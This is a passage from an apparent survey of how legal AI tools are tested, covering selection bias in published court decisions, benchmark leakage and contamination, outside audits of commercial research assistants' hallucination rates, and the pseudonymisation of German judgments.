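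*Judge AI* (2026) gives a language model the materials from earlier experiments on how people decide cases. It avoids published opinions partly because they are a selected group and the model may have seen them in training. Such an experiment can show how a model responds to a particular change in the facts, but one set of materials isn't enough to estimate how often the model would be right across a court's caseload.

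### Estimating the bias without a full record

American trial judges make most rulings on evidence aloud, so the only record is a transcript, which is often on paper and expensive to obtain. Cheng studied rulings on whether to let an expert tell the jury why people confess to crimes they didn't commit.

He expected the published rulings to overrepresent cases in which the judge excluded a defence expert. Judges may feel obliged to explain in writing why they kept out an important defence witness, but they have little reason to do so when they let the expert testify. The defence can also appeal after a conviction, but the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal, so appeals courts mostly see cases in which the judge excluded the expert.

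Cheng adapted a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and catch another batch. If most of the second batch have tags, the pond probably holds few other fish. Two legal databases can serve as the two catches. Suppose each database contains 40 rulings that exclude an expert, and 32 of these appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50, of which 48 appear in at least one database. Each database also contains 10 rulings that admit an expert, with 4 in both. The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 4 = 25, of which only 16 appear in at least one database. Judges admit the expert in 25% of the rulings in the databases (16 of 64), but in an estimated 33% of all rulings (25 of 75).

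Cheng's own, more elaborate model allows for some cases being more noticeable than others, higher courts getting more attention, and databases including everything in the official reports. He applied it to 136 opinions from 110 cases. Judges had admitted the expert in 16% of the visible rulings, and the corrected estimate was 28%. But the 95% interval ran from 10% to 79%, and the results were consistent with no bias.

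In simulations with a true rate of 33% and strong bias, the visible rate was 14% and the model estimated 35%. The simulated data largely fitted the model's assumptions, but data from real databases may not. The method fails if some rulings have no chance of appearing in any database, or if different databases favour different outcomes.

### When nothing is known about the missing cases

A tester who assumes nothing about the unseen cases can only set upper and lower limits on a system's accuracy, and the same is true of claimants' success rates. If 10% of cases are visible and the system is right in 84% of them, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 8.4%, if it got every unseen case wrong, to 98.4%, if it got them all right.

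The distance between the limits always equals the share of cases that the tester can't see. Wu and Yang estimate 68% coverage for Chinese criminal cases, so with the same score, accuracy would be between 57% and 89%.

A system that is right on 84% of visible cases is unlikely to get every other case wrong, so a tester might assume that its accuracy on the unseen cases is between 50% and 90%. This narrows the range for its overall accuracy to between 53% and 89%. The tester should state the assumption next to the score, because the result depends mostly on it.

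A small random sample of the unpublished cases would help far more than a larger sample of the published ones. If the court ran the system on 100 unpublished cases chosen at random and had lawyers mark the answers, the 95% margin of error on those cases would be at most about 10 percentage points either way. The range for overall accuracy would shrink from 90 points to about 18. The court would not have to release any judgments, as long as outsiders trusted it to choose and mark the cases fairly.

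### When published cases are the right test

A developer could object that these differences are irrelevant to a tool meant only to state the law. In the US federal appeals courts, only published opinions bind later panels, and the courts are supposed to choose which opinions to publish with that in mind. The Fourth Circuit's criteria, which Varsava describes as typical, include whether an opinion establishes or clarifies a rule of law. Many judges defend the system on these grounds. Judge Boyce Martin argued that publishing everything would make the law harder to follow, and Judge Diane Sykes said that unpublished opinions can mislead because they tend to depend on particular facts and give only brief reasons.

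The objection is right about questions that ask what the legal rule is. If a lawyer asks what an employee has to prove in a retaliation claim in the Fourth Circuit, the answer is in the binding opinions, and thousands of routine affirmances would not change it. To test a tool that answers such questions, the tester should sample questions about legal rules, and the share of people without lawyers in the court's caseload doesn't matter.

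It is weaker when users ask how a rule applies to their own situation. Judges published opinions in only 3.5% of prisoners' civil rights appeals, so many examples of how courts apply the rules to prisoners are unpublished. Not all unpublished opinions are routine. Appeals courts issued 24,369 unpublished reversals or partial reversals between 2008 and 2018, each finding that a lower court or agency had made some mistake. Posner considered the criteria for publication too vague to guide judges, and Varsava's results suggest that who wrote an opinion also affects whether it is published.

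The argument also depends on how a country chooses what to publish. It applies reasonably well to Japan, where the courts' website contains judgments chosen for their value as references, but not to China, where the rules require courts to publish most judgments whether or not they matter to anyone but the parties.

The objection fails for predictors and drafting aids, even in the United States, because their users need help with whatever cases come in. If an appeals court used AI to help draft its immigration rulings, about 94% of the drafts would be for unpublished rulings, which a test on published opinions leaves out.

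## Experiments with models tested on court records

Comparing published decisions with dockets shows how the two sets of cases differ, but not how much the difference affects a particular model. To measure this, researchers run the same model on different records, or on the same records with something removed, and see how much its score changes.

### Cases that never reach trial

Most research on predicting Chinese criminal cases uses trial judgments, but the acquittal rate in cases brought by prosecutors has been below 0.1% since 2010. Prosecutors review every case before trial and drop some, so a test built from judgments contains almost no defendants who should go free.

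Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, built a test from this earlier stage (LJP stands for legal judgment prediction). Their dataset, PDP-Bench, contains 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges. The model reads about the suspect, the procedure so far, the facts and the evidence, and then chooses one of four outcomes:

- prosecution
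- no prosecution, because the evidence is insufficient
- statutory non-prosecution, because the law rules out liability, for example if the suspect acted in self-defence
- discretionary non-prosecution, because the suspect committed a crime but the prosecutors waive punishment

The researchers collected the decisions from prosecutors' public websites. A language model flagged texts that revealed the answer, such as by stating that the evidence was sufficient, and two legal experts removed that wording. The experts also added to a few facts sections that were too short to support the decision, so those texts differ slightly from what the prosecutors wrote.

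Lu and colleagues tested seven models on this task. For comparison, they had the same models predict the charge in 4,000 cases from CAIL2018, a public dataset of Chinese criminal judgments. They scored both tasks by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 counts every case equally and is close to accuracy.

| Model | Charge prediction, macro-F1 | Four-way decision, macro-F1 | Four-way decision, micro-F1 |
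|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The average macro-F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.58, but this drop doesn't measure how much trial records inflate a model's score, because the two tasks use different documents and have different numbers of possible answers (more than 200 in one, four in the other). CAIL2018 has also been public since 2018, so the models may have seen some of its cases in training.

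Average F1 on PDP-Bench was 0.90 for prosecution, 0.59 for insufficient evidence, 0.42 for statutory non-prosecution and 0.39 for discretionary non-prosecution. The models did worst on suspects who were not liable or whom prosecutors chose not to prosecute, and these suspects rarely appear in trial judgments. Overall accuracy hides this weakness. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, matched GPT-5.4 on micro-F1, but its F1 on cases with insufficient evidence was 0.02.

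The mix of cases also changes the score. Lu and colleagues tested five of the models on a sample of 100 cases, with 25 for each outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 for statutory non-prosecution was 0.85 on this sample and 0.56 on the full dataset, with the same instructions. Prosecutions far outnumber the other outcomes in the full dataset, so even if the model mislabels only a small share of them as statutory non-prosecution, those errors can outnumber the few real cases and lower its precision.

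Lu and colleagues kept the published proportions in the full dataset because they think test data should have the same mix of cases as real use. But they acknowledge that Chinese authorities publish non-prosecutions far less often than prosecutions. The dataset therefore understates how often prosecutors drop a case, and the models' F1 scores on dropped cases might be higher in a real prosecutor's office. Reweighting could correct the proportions but would not help if prosecutors tend to publish the non-prosecutions that are easiest to justify.

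Changing the mix of training cases did not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on sets of 2,000 decisions, rewarding it for each correct answer. When 55% of the training cases had insufficient evidence, the model learned to predict that outcome far too often. Its recall for the outcome rose from 0.24 to 0.91, but its precision fell from 0.64 to 0.08 and its F1 from 0.34 to 0.14.

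Matched cases test more directly whether a model notices the facts that decide guilt. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made 11,478 pairs from CAIL2018 cases, changing one decisive fact in one version of each pair so that the charge no longer held. They found that models may return a guilty verdict for both versions. Adjusting a small model's internal activity enough to reverse its wrong guilty verdicts also weakened its correct verdicts in the matching cases. A shortage of innocent defendants in the training data may be the cause of the bias, but the experiment doesn't test that.

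### Clues to the outcome in the text

A judge writes a judgment after deciding the case, so even the account of the facts may contain clues to the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 13,253 judgments, containing 33,158 separate claims, from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. For each claim, a model received a few words describing it and a summary of the case facts, averaging about 80 tokens (words or parts of words). The model then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

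Language models wrote both the descriptions and the summaries, and were instructed to leave the outcome out of the summaries. Legal experts read the 1,128 claims in the test set, and at least one annotator still found language revealing the outcome in 289 of them, about a quarter. Most of the models tested scored higher on those claims than on the rest.

The researchers then examined the best simple model, which bases its predictions on three-word phrases. It gave a lot of weight to phrases like "claimant failed to". The researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek, to identify which of the 5,000 phrases in the simple model's vocabulary might disclose the result. It flagged 200, and they used this list in three experiments.

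| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model, all phrases available | 0.623 |
| New model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 0.561 |
| Original model, the 200 phrases hidden during the test | 0.609 |
| New model trained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Employment law specialists with the same information | about 0.51 |

A model that always predicted a loss would score about 0.22, so the 200 phrases alone carry a lot of information about the result. But a model trained without them scored only 0.007 lower than the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable for prediction research if researchers check them for such clues.

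That conclusion depends on the list being good, and the evidence for this is weak. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. DeepSeek's judgments matched the doctoral candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. The list probably misses some clues that the retrained model could still use, so the score of 0.616 may still be too high as an estimate of how well the model could forecast a pending case. The list may also include phrases that are not clues. "Unauthorised deduction from" is part of the name of a type of wage claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing.

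Unlike the specialists, the model had learned from thousands of summaries which expressions go with which results, so its higher score does not mean that it understands employment law better than they do.

Testing on documents written before the judgment would avoid the problem. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when they used pre-judgment documents instead of summaries of judgments. Part of the drop could be because the earlier documents may not contain everything the court considered. In the Employment Tribunal, researchers mostly can't get the claim forms and employers' responses, so the fairest test depends on records that are harder to obtain than the judgments.

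Tests built from court registries can contain even more obvious clues to the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on decisions from five European countries, using labels that the courts had already attached, such as the type of court or document. These labels often appear in the text of the decisions. A keyword search identified the form of Dutch decisions with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common form. When Ovcharov replaced the label names with a blank marker, one model's accuracy on the Dutch task fell from 100% to 52%, but Claude Sonnet 5's was essentially unchanged.

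Ovcharov also had models predict the outcome of French cases from the facts alone, with the ruling removed. Seven of the models were right in 30% to 41% of cases, and some did no better than always choosing the most common outcome, which would have been right in 32%. The data cover only one country, and 93% of the decisions came from its highest ordinary court, but the results suggest that models may have little to base a prediction on once the ruling is removed.

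Researchers had identified the problem years earlier. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers in 2023 and found only 12 genuine prediction studies. They also criticized some papers for removing the verdict but using an account of the facts that the court had written after deciding.

Researchers still use courts' own accounts of the facts. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, November 2026) has models read the court's findings of fact and write the reasoning and the ruling. This suits a drafting aid, which a judge could use after settling the facts, but it provides little evidence of whether a model could tell a client her chances beforehand.

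All 3,462 judgments in ChJGBench come from China Judgments Online, so the test has the same gaps as the website. It includes 790 administrative judgments from 2019 to 2024, although He Haibo found hardly any administrative cases from 2022 online when he looked. Hu and colleagues oversampled rare types of case, which broadens coverage, but they could only choose from what was online.

### When the model may have seen the case

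Benchmark contamination inflates scores because the model may remember test cases from its training data. Suppose a model is right in 95% of the cases it saw in training and 70% of the others. If it saw 40% of the test cases, it will score 80%, but a lawyer with a new case should expect 70%. Outsiders usually can't check for this directly, because developers keep their training data secret.

The usual indirect check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop suggests that the model had memorised the older material, as with the programming puzzles that Kapoor and colleagues describe. They warn, however, that the absence of a drop doesn't prove the test is free of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) finds that the size of the drop can depend heavily on how researchers construct the questions. Scores on court decisions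 can also change because the law and the mix of cases change over time. For example, a model could do worse on 2026 judgments simply because they apply a new statute.

Another method tests whether a model recognises the exact text. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) applies it to SARA, a tax-law dataset. The model sees several versions of an item and has to choose the one that matches the dataset. If it does this much better than chance, it has probably seen the dataset. The researchers also wrote new synthetic tax cases that no model could have memorised in training, but real people did not bring these cases.

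In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used CaseHOLD, a test built from US court opinions, to measure how much models rely on knowing American cases. Each of its 5,314 questions gives a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the holding (what the earlier court decided) removed. The model has to choose the right holding from five options.

With the full passage, the ten models in the study scored between 67% and 88%. Demir then removed the passage and left only the citation, which gives the case's name and where to find it. The strongest models still chose the right holding about 75% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so they must have learned a good deal of case law in training. But when Demir restored the passage and disguised the case names and citations, scores fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models did not need to recognise the case to answer.

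The small drop doesn't settle whether the test is contaminated. Disguising a passage changes only its names and citations, so a model that had memorised the original might still recognise it. Demir acknowledges that his checks can't rule this out. The opinions all date from before 2021, so they have had years to get into training data.

Some of this memory is useful, since a lawyer would want a research tool to recall what a leading case held. But it misleads a buyer who takes the score as a guide to less familiar cases, such as a routine dismissal that nobody has discussed online.

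Unpublished decisions can be a cleaner test, but a model might score lower on them only because the cases differ from published ones, as unpublished US appeals do. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester would have to compare published and unpublished decisions from the same court and period, with the same type of case and similar parties, which none of these studies did.

A tester would also have to keep the decisions out of later training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a user could add exam questions to a model's training data by typing them into ChatGPT. A lawyer who uploads an unpublished judgment might do the same, so a test set that was clean for one model could be contaminated for its successor.

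### When the right decision is missing

The decision a lawyer needs may not be in the database, but in most tests the correct answer is among the options. Demir simulated missing decisions by replacing the correct holding in 1,670 of the CaseHOLD questions with a similar one from another case, and adding a "none of these" option to every question.

All ten models became less accurate, by 10 to 19 percentage points. The six ordinary language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no correct one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the six, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 78%.

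The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of these, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that listed no right holding. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did list the right holding, compared with 4% for Gemini.

When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions that a person would have to check even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A law firm might accept that trade-off, since a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

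Demir's experiment covers only one kind of gap, in which a similar holding from another case replaces the missing one, and the models don't search a database. Still, it suggests that a tester who uses only questions with published answers will miss a common and serious error.

### Supplying the precedents

A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the relevant case or because it can't apply it. To separate these causes, *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tests models on each question with and without the relevant precedents.

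The questions come from the Korean bar exam. The test has 283 multiple-choice questions with 1,103 precedents and 169 essay questions with 550. The researchers took the precedents from expert commentaries on the exam, which use them to explain the answers. They tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Type of model | Number of models | Multiple choice, question alone | Multiple choice, with precedents |
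|---|---|---|---|
| Large, trained to reason step by step | 9 | 51.2% | 81.7% |
| Small, trained to reason step by step | 7 | 37.5% | 70.6% |
| Large, general | 8 | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Small, general | 7 | 28.9% | 47.9% |

Guessing would score 20% on this test, and the human pass mark is 68.7%. No model reached the pass mark without the precedents. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.1% without them and 89.3% with them. Models made many of their errors on this test because they lacked knowledge of Korean cases.

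Models can rank differently on the two scores. A.X 4.0, a Korean model, came first among the large general models when they had only the questions, but fell behind four of them when they also had precedents. The ranking with precedents is more relevant to a firm that plans to connect a model to a good case database, while the ranking without them is more relevant to someone using a chatbot that has no such database.

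Essays were harder, with a best score of 60.5% without precedents and 74.9% with them. A language model marked the essays against a checklist of points for each question. Its marks correlated at about 0.8 with those of Korean lawyers, but only about 0.7 on the hardest fifth of the questions, so small differences between models on those questions mean little.

A test that supplies the right precedents doesn't measure whether a model can find them, as a research assistant must. In an earlier Korean study that Oh and colleagues cite, access to public datasets of precedents and statutes barely improved models' performance on bar exam questions. The datasets may have lacked the right decisions, or the search may have failed to find them. The two studies used different questions and models, so comparing them can't show which explanation is correct.

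The score with precedents may not measure only reasoning either. If an answer option closely restates a precedent, a model can match the wording without working through the law. The exams are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

The benchmark contains only questions whose commentaries cite at least one precedent. It therefore leaves out problems that depend only on a statute, as well as the disputed facts and incomplete information that real clients bring. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) covers some of what is missing, using Korean precedents and records of legal consultations. It tests whether a model can tell that a rule is no longer valid, notice that it has too little information to answer, and understand why courts changed their position. Recent models did poorly on all three.

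LBox, a Korean legal AI company with a large private collection of cases, helped build the Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark. One of the benchmark's three researchers, Kyoung-Woon On, works for LBox, and the other two did most of their work on the benchmark there. They used LBox's search engine to retrieve the precedents. The company's name is also on LBOX OPEN, a free dataset of 147,000 Korean precedents described in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Korean Legal Language Understanding and Judgement Prediction*.

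LBox's involvement probably did little to skew this particular test. The researchers used exam commentaries to choose the precedents and released the data and scoring code, and none of the models in the results is LBox's. An outsider could have bought the 1,653 precedents from the courts for about 1.65 million won, at 1,000 won each. A test built from ordinary clients' questions would be harder to reproduce, because no commentary would list the relevant decisions. Somebody would have to find them by searching a large collection like the one LBox already has.

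## Outside tests of legal products on sale

AI research assistants sold to law firms combine a language model, a case collection and search software, and vendors disclose little about any of the three. These products usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from passages the search software finds.

Outside testers see the product's answer and sometimes a list of the documents that the search found. They can't see which passages the model received, how the search ranked them or which decisions are missing from the collection. So they type in questions as a customer would, save the answers, and open every cited source to check whether it supports the claim.

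### The Stanford-led study of 2024

By early 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, were selling such assistants with strong promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination usually means something false that a model made up. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without a case database.

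They put 202 questions to each system:

- 80 general research questions, such as practice questions for the bar exam
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the court or the date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote a particular opinion
- 22 questions that contain a mistake about the law, to see whether the product corrects it

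The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose them afterwards based on the results. LexisNexis' terms forbid automated queries, and the team pasted each question into the products by hand.

If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. "Yes" without a citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer. "No" is a hallucination. So is "yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning and does not support the claim. A single false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination.

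One of three people graded each answer. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and chose the same label for 41 (85%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 37% agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. That much disagreement makes a gap of two or three points between products inconclusive, but the main gaps in this study were much larger.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
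|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding those answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

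Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw did worse than Lexis partly because its answers were longer and so had more room for error. By a rough calculation, length would account for about half the gap between Lexis's hallucination rate of 17% and Westlaw's 33%. If every word in a Westlaw answer had carried the same risk as a word in a Lexis answer, about 26% of Westlaw's answers would have contained a hallucination.

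### Errors that only the cited case reveals

In one answer, Westlaw's tool described *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California decision, as finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable. The case exists, the citation is correct and the dispute was about such a ban. But the trial court had found the ban unenforceable, and the appeal court reversed that finding in *Doo*. To catch this error, a checker has to open the decision and read far enough to see which court held what.

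Magesh and colleagues found several errors of this kind. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool presented a company's own policy as a ruling of the court. All these citations would pass a check that the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which the cited authority must support the claim for the right court, date and jurisdiction.

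American checkers could find these errors because they could open the cases. When a court has not released a decision, a checker can at most look for traces of it elsewhere, so the result depends on how complete her reference collection is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured this effect by asking four general models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checking every statute article they cited against lists drawn from court decisions. With a list from about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented, but this fell to between 0.1% and 1.1% for the same answers with a list from 58 million decisions.

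Ovcharov confirmed in a separate register of legislation that all 54 citations flagged using the smaller list were to real articles. Four citations were missing from the larger list too. Two were to articles that did not exist, and one was to a real article that no court in the collection had cited. He could not classify the fourth, which was to an article that may have been repealed. A tester who can't find a cited judgment usually has no second register to check.

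### The vendors' objections

The first version of the Stanford-led study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. According to *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), from the legal technology news site LawNext, critics objected that this compared different kinds of products. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put one of the study's example questions to the Westlaw tool, which answered it correctly. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. The Westlaw tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

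Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, replied on behalf of Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. He thought the Stanford-led team had used types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

This objection has some force, since lawyers probably don't often ask who wrote an opinion. But it can't account for the whole gap. Westlaw's tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately. Even if all 85 were among the 150 general and court-specific questions, its accuracy on those would be only 57%. The remaining difference could come from harder questions or stricter grading. Dahn reported the 90% figure without publishing the questions or the graded answers, so outsiders can't tell.

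LexisNexis objected to the broad definition of hallucination and said its own analysis showed a much lower rate. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said the company's promise covered only citations with a link that the user can open. He also said the company had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. LexisNexis still publicised the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, because its product had beaten Ask Practical Law AI.

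Magesh and colleagues answer that, under the narrow definition, a product could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be free of hallucinations. They accept that their questions were harder than average. They were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating how often lawyers get a false answer in daily use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The peer-reviewed version, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, gives the same range of hallucination rates, 17% to 33%.

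### Newer comparisons

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, published its first report on legal products in February 2025. The report covers products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. Law firms set the tasks, such as summarising documents and analysing transcripts, and software scored the results against model answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals AI left legal research for a separate report.

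That second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on about 200 questions on US law. Firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote the questions and the expected answers and sources. Lawyers at another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

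The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored about six points higher for their sources.

These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024. Under the Stanford-led team's rules, one false statement is enough to fail an answer, so longer answers are riskier. Vals AI's graders gave partial credit to answers with minor errors and took marks off for leaving out part of the expected answer, which favours longer answers. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because their answers were short.

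The ranking within the group is also shaky. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated legal work at three known levels of quality and had practising lawyers judge it in two ways. The lawyers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true order when they compared two pieces side by side, but 0.15 when they scored each piece against a checklist. Vals AI's graders may have done better than the lawyers using the checklist, because they had a simpler scale and reference answers, but a four-point spread is still a weak basis for choosing a product.

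The largest vendors are missing from Vals AI's benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before the results appear, and a vendor with a poor score has a reason to do so. The published scores are therefore a selected sample, much as published judgments are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

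Researchers who can get a subscription can test the missing vendors' products without the vendors' consent. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for surveying the law of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The reference answers came from tables that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

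| Tool | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |

Westlaw's tool found nearly every state that had a given rule, but half of its positive answers were wrong. The Lexis tool missed most of these states. Westlaw's result may be partly due to its 300-character query limit, which forced the researchers to cut most of the background from their questions. The Lexis tool accepted 5,000 characters.

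The reference answers also contained mistakes. STARA, a research tool built by some of the same team, scored 83% at first. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found that many were rules the government's attorneys had missed, and its accuracy rose to 92%. The attorneys had listed ten states with self-employment programmes, for example, and STARA found five more, two of which Lexis+ AI had also named. The researchers did not recheck all the commercial tools' errors, so those tools' scores of 58% and 64% may be somewhat too low and are not comparable with STARA's 92%.

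Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated in October 2026, has 262 questions written by experts on US immigration law. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 75%, but the benchmark ranks general models, not products that add a case collection. In Singapore, the testing company Resaro examined LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* warns that small changes in a question's framing can change the correct answer, so each question needs enough context to have only one correct answer. *From Process to Evidence*, a review published in July 2026, notes that such studies appear slowly and measure different tasks. Of the tests described here, only the one from spring 2024 scored Lexis and Westlaw on case law.

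### What a test from outside can't settle

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the product failed. Magesh and colleagues tried to work this out by comparing each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the search had found. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
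| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These shares are informed guesses. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax deadlines, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had received too short an excerpt or had failed to use what was in it. In the United States, a tester can at least search the vendor's ordinary database for the right case and, if it is there, rule out a gap in the collection. In the 2025 test, Midpage and ChatGPT each returned a message on eight questions that they could not find the right documents, which could mean that the collection lacked them or that the search missed them.

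Sometimes testers can find the cause of a product's errors only by examining its code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of a DNA analysis program used in criminal cases. The auditors found that the program left out weakly informative data, which led it to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Its documentation did not disclose this choice. The auditors had the code only because a judge had ordered its release. In disputes over a similar program, courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings.

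Test results also go out of date. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it. Repeating the old questions would not settle whether a new version is better, because the vendor received them during the first test and could have fixed only those answers. Lost access can also prevent testers from correcting mistakes. Vals AI had to drop a question that named the wrong jurisdiction because it discovered the error at the end of grading, after the vendors had cut off its access.

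None of these tests measures how a product handles matters whose decisions outsiders can't read. The reference answers in Vals AI's released samples link mostly to free websites, so these questions concern law that anyone can look up. Before grading, Vals AI removed links to vendors' private sources, but not public links, to hide which product had written each answer. This would have made it harder for a grader to confirm a sound citation to a decision that only the vendor holds. If a tester checks 100 citations and finds that 80 support the point, 8 don't, and 12 are to decisions she can't open, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 20%.

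American testers have this problem less often than most, since the binding opinions of the federal appeals courts are public. They still had to ask Thomson Reuters for access, paste in questions by hand and grade every answer themselves. A tester in China would face the same closed products and also could not read the judgments in most civil cases.

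## Accuracy tests of pseudonymisation software

German courts issue about 1.5 million judgments a year and publish fewer than 3% of them, mostly from the higher courts. Evert (2024), in *Deep text anonymisation for German legal documents*, attributes the low rate to the cost of removing names by hand. Choi and colleagues report that this work typically takes about two weeks per document in South Korea. If software could remove names reliably, courts could release far more decisions, and testers of other legal AI systems would have to guess less about the unpublished ones.

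### What the software has to hide

Direct identifiers (names, addresses, phone numbers, number plates and dates of birth) are the easy part of defining what courts must hide. German courts have held that re-identification must take an unreasonable amount of time, money and effort. Under that standard, a court may also have to hide a person's job, an illness or the only red house in a village. Evert's team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg labels each sensitive passage with a category and a risk level, and rates names, addresses and number plates as high risk.

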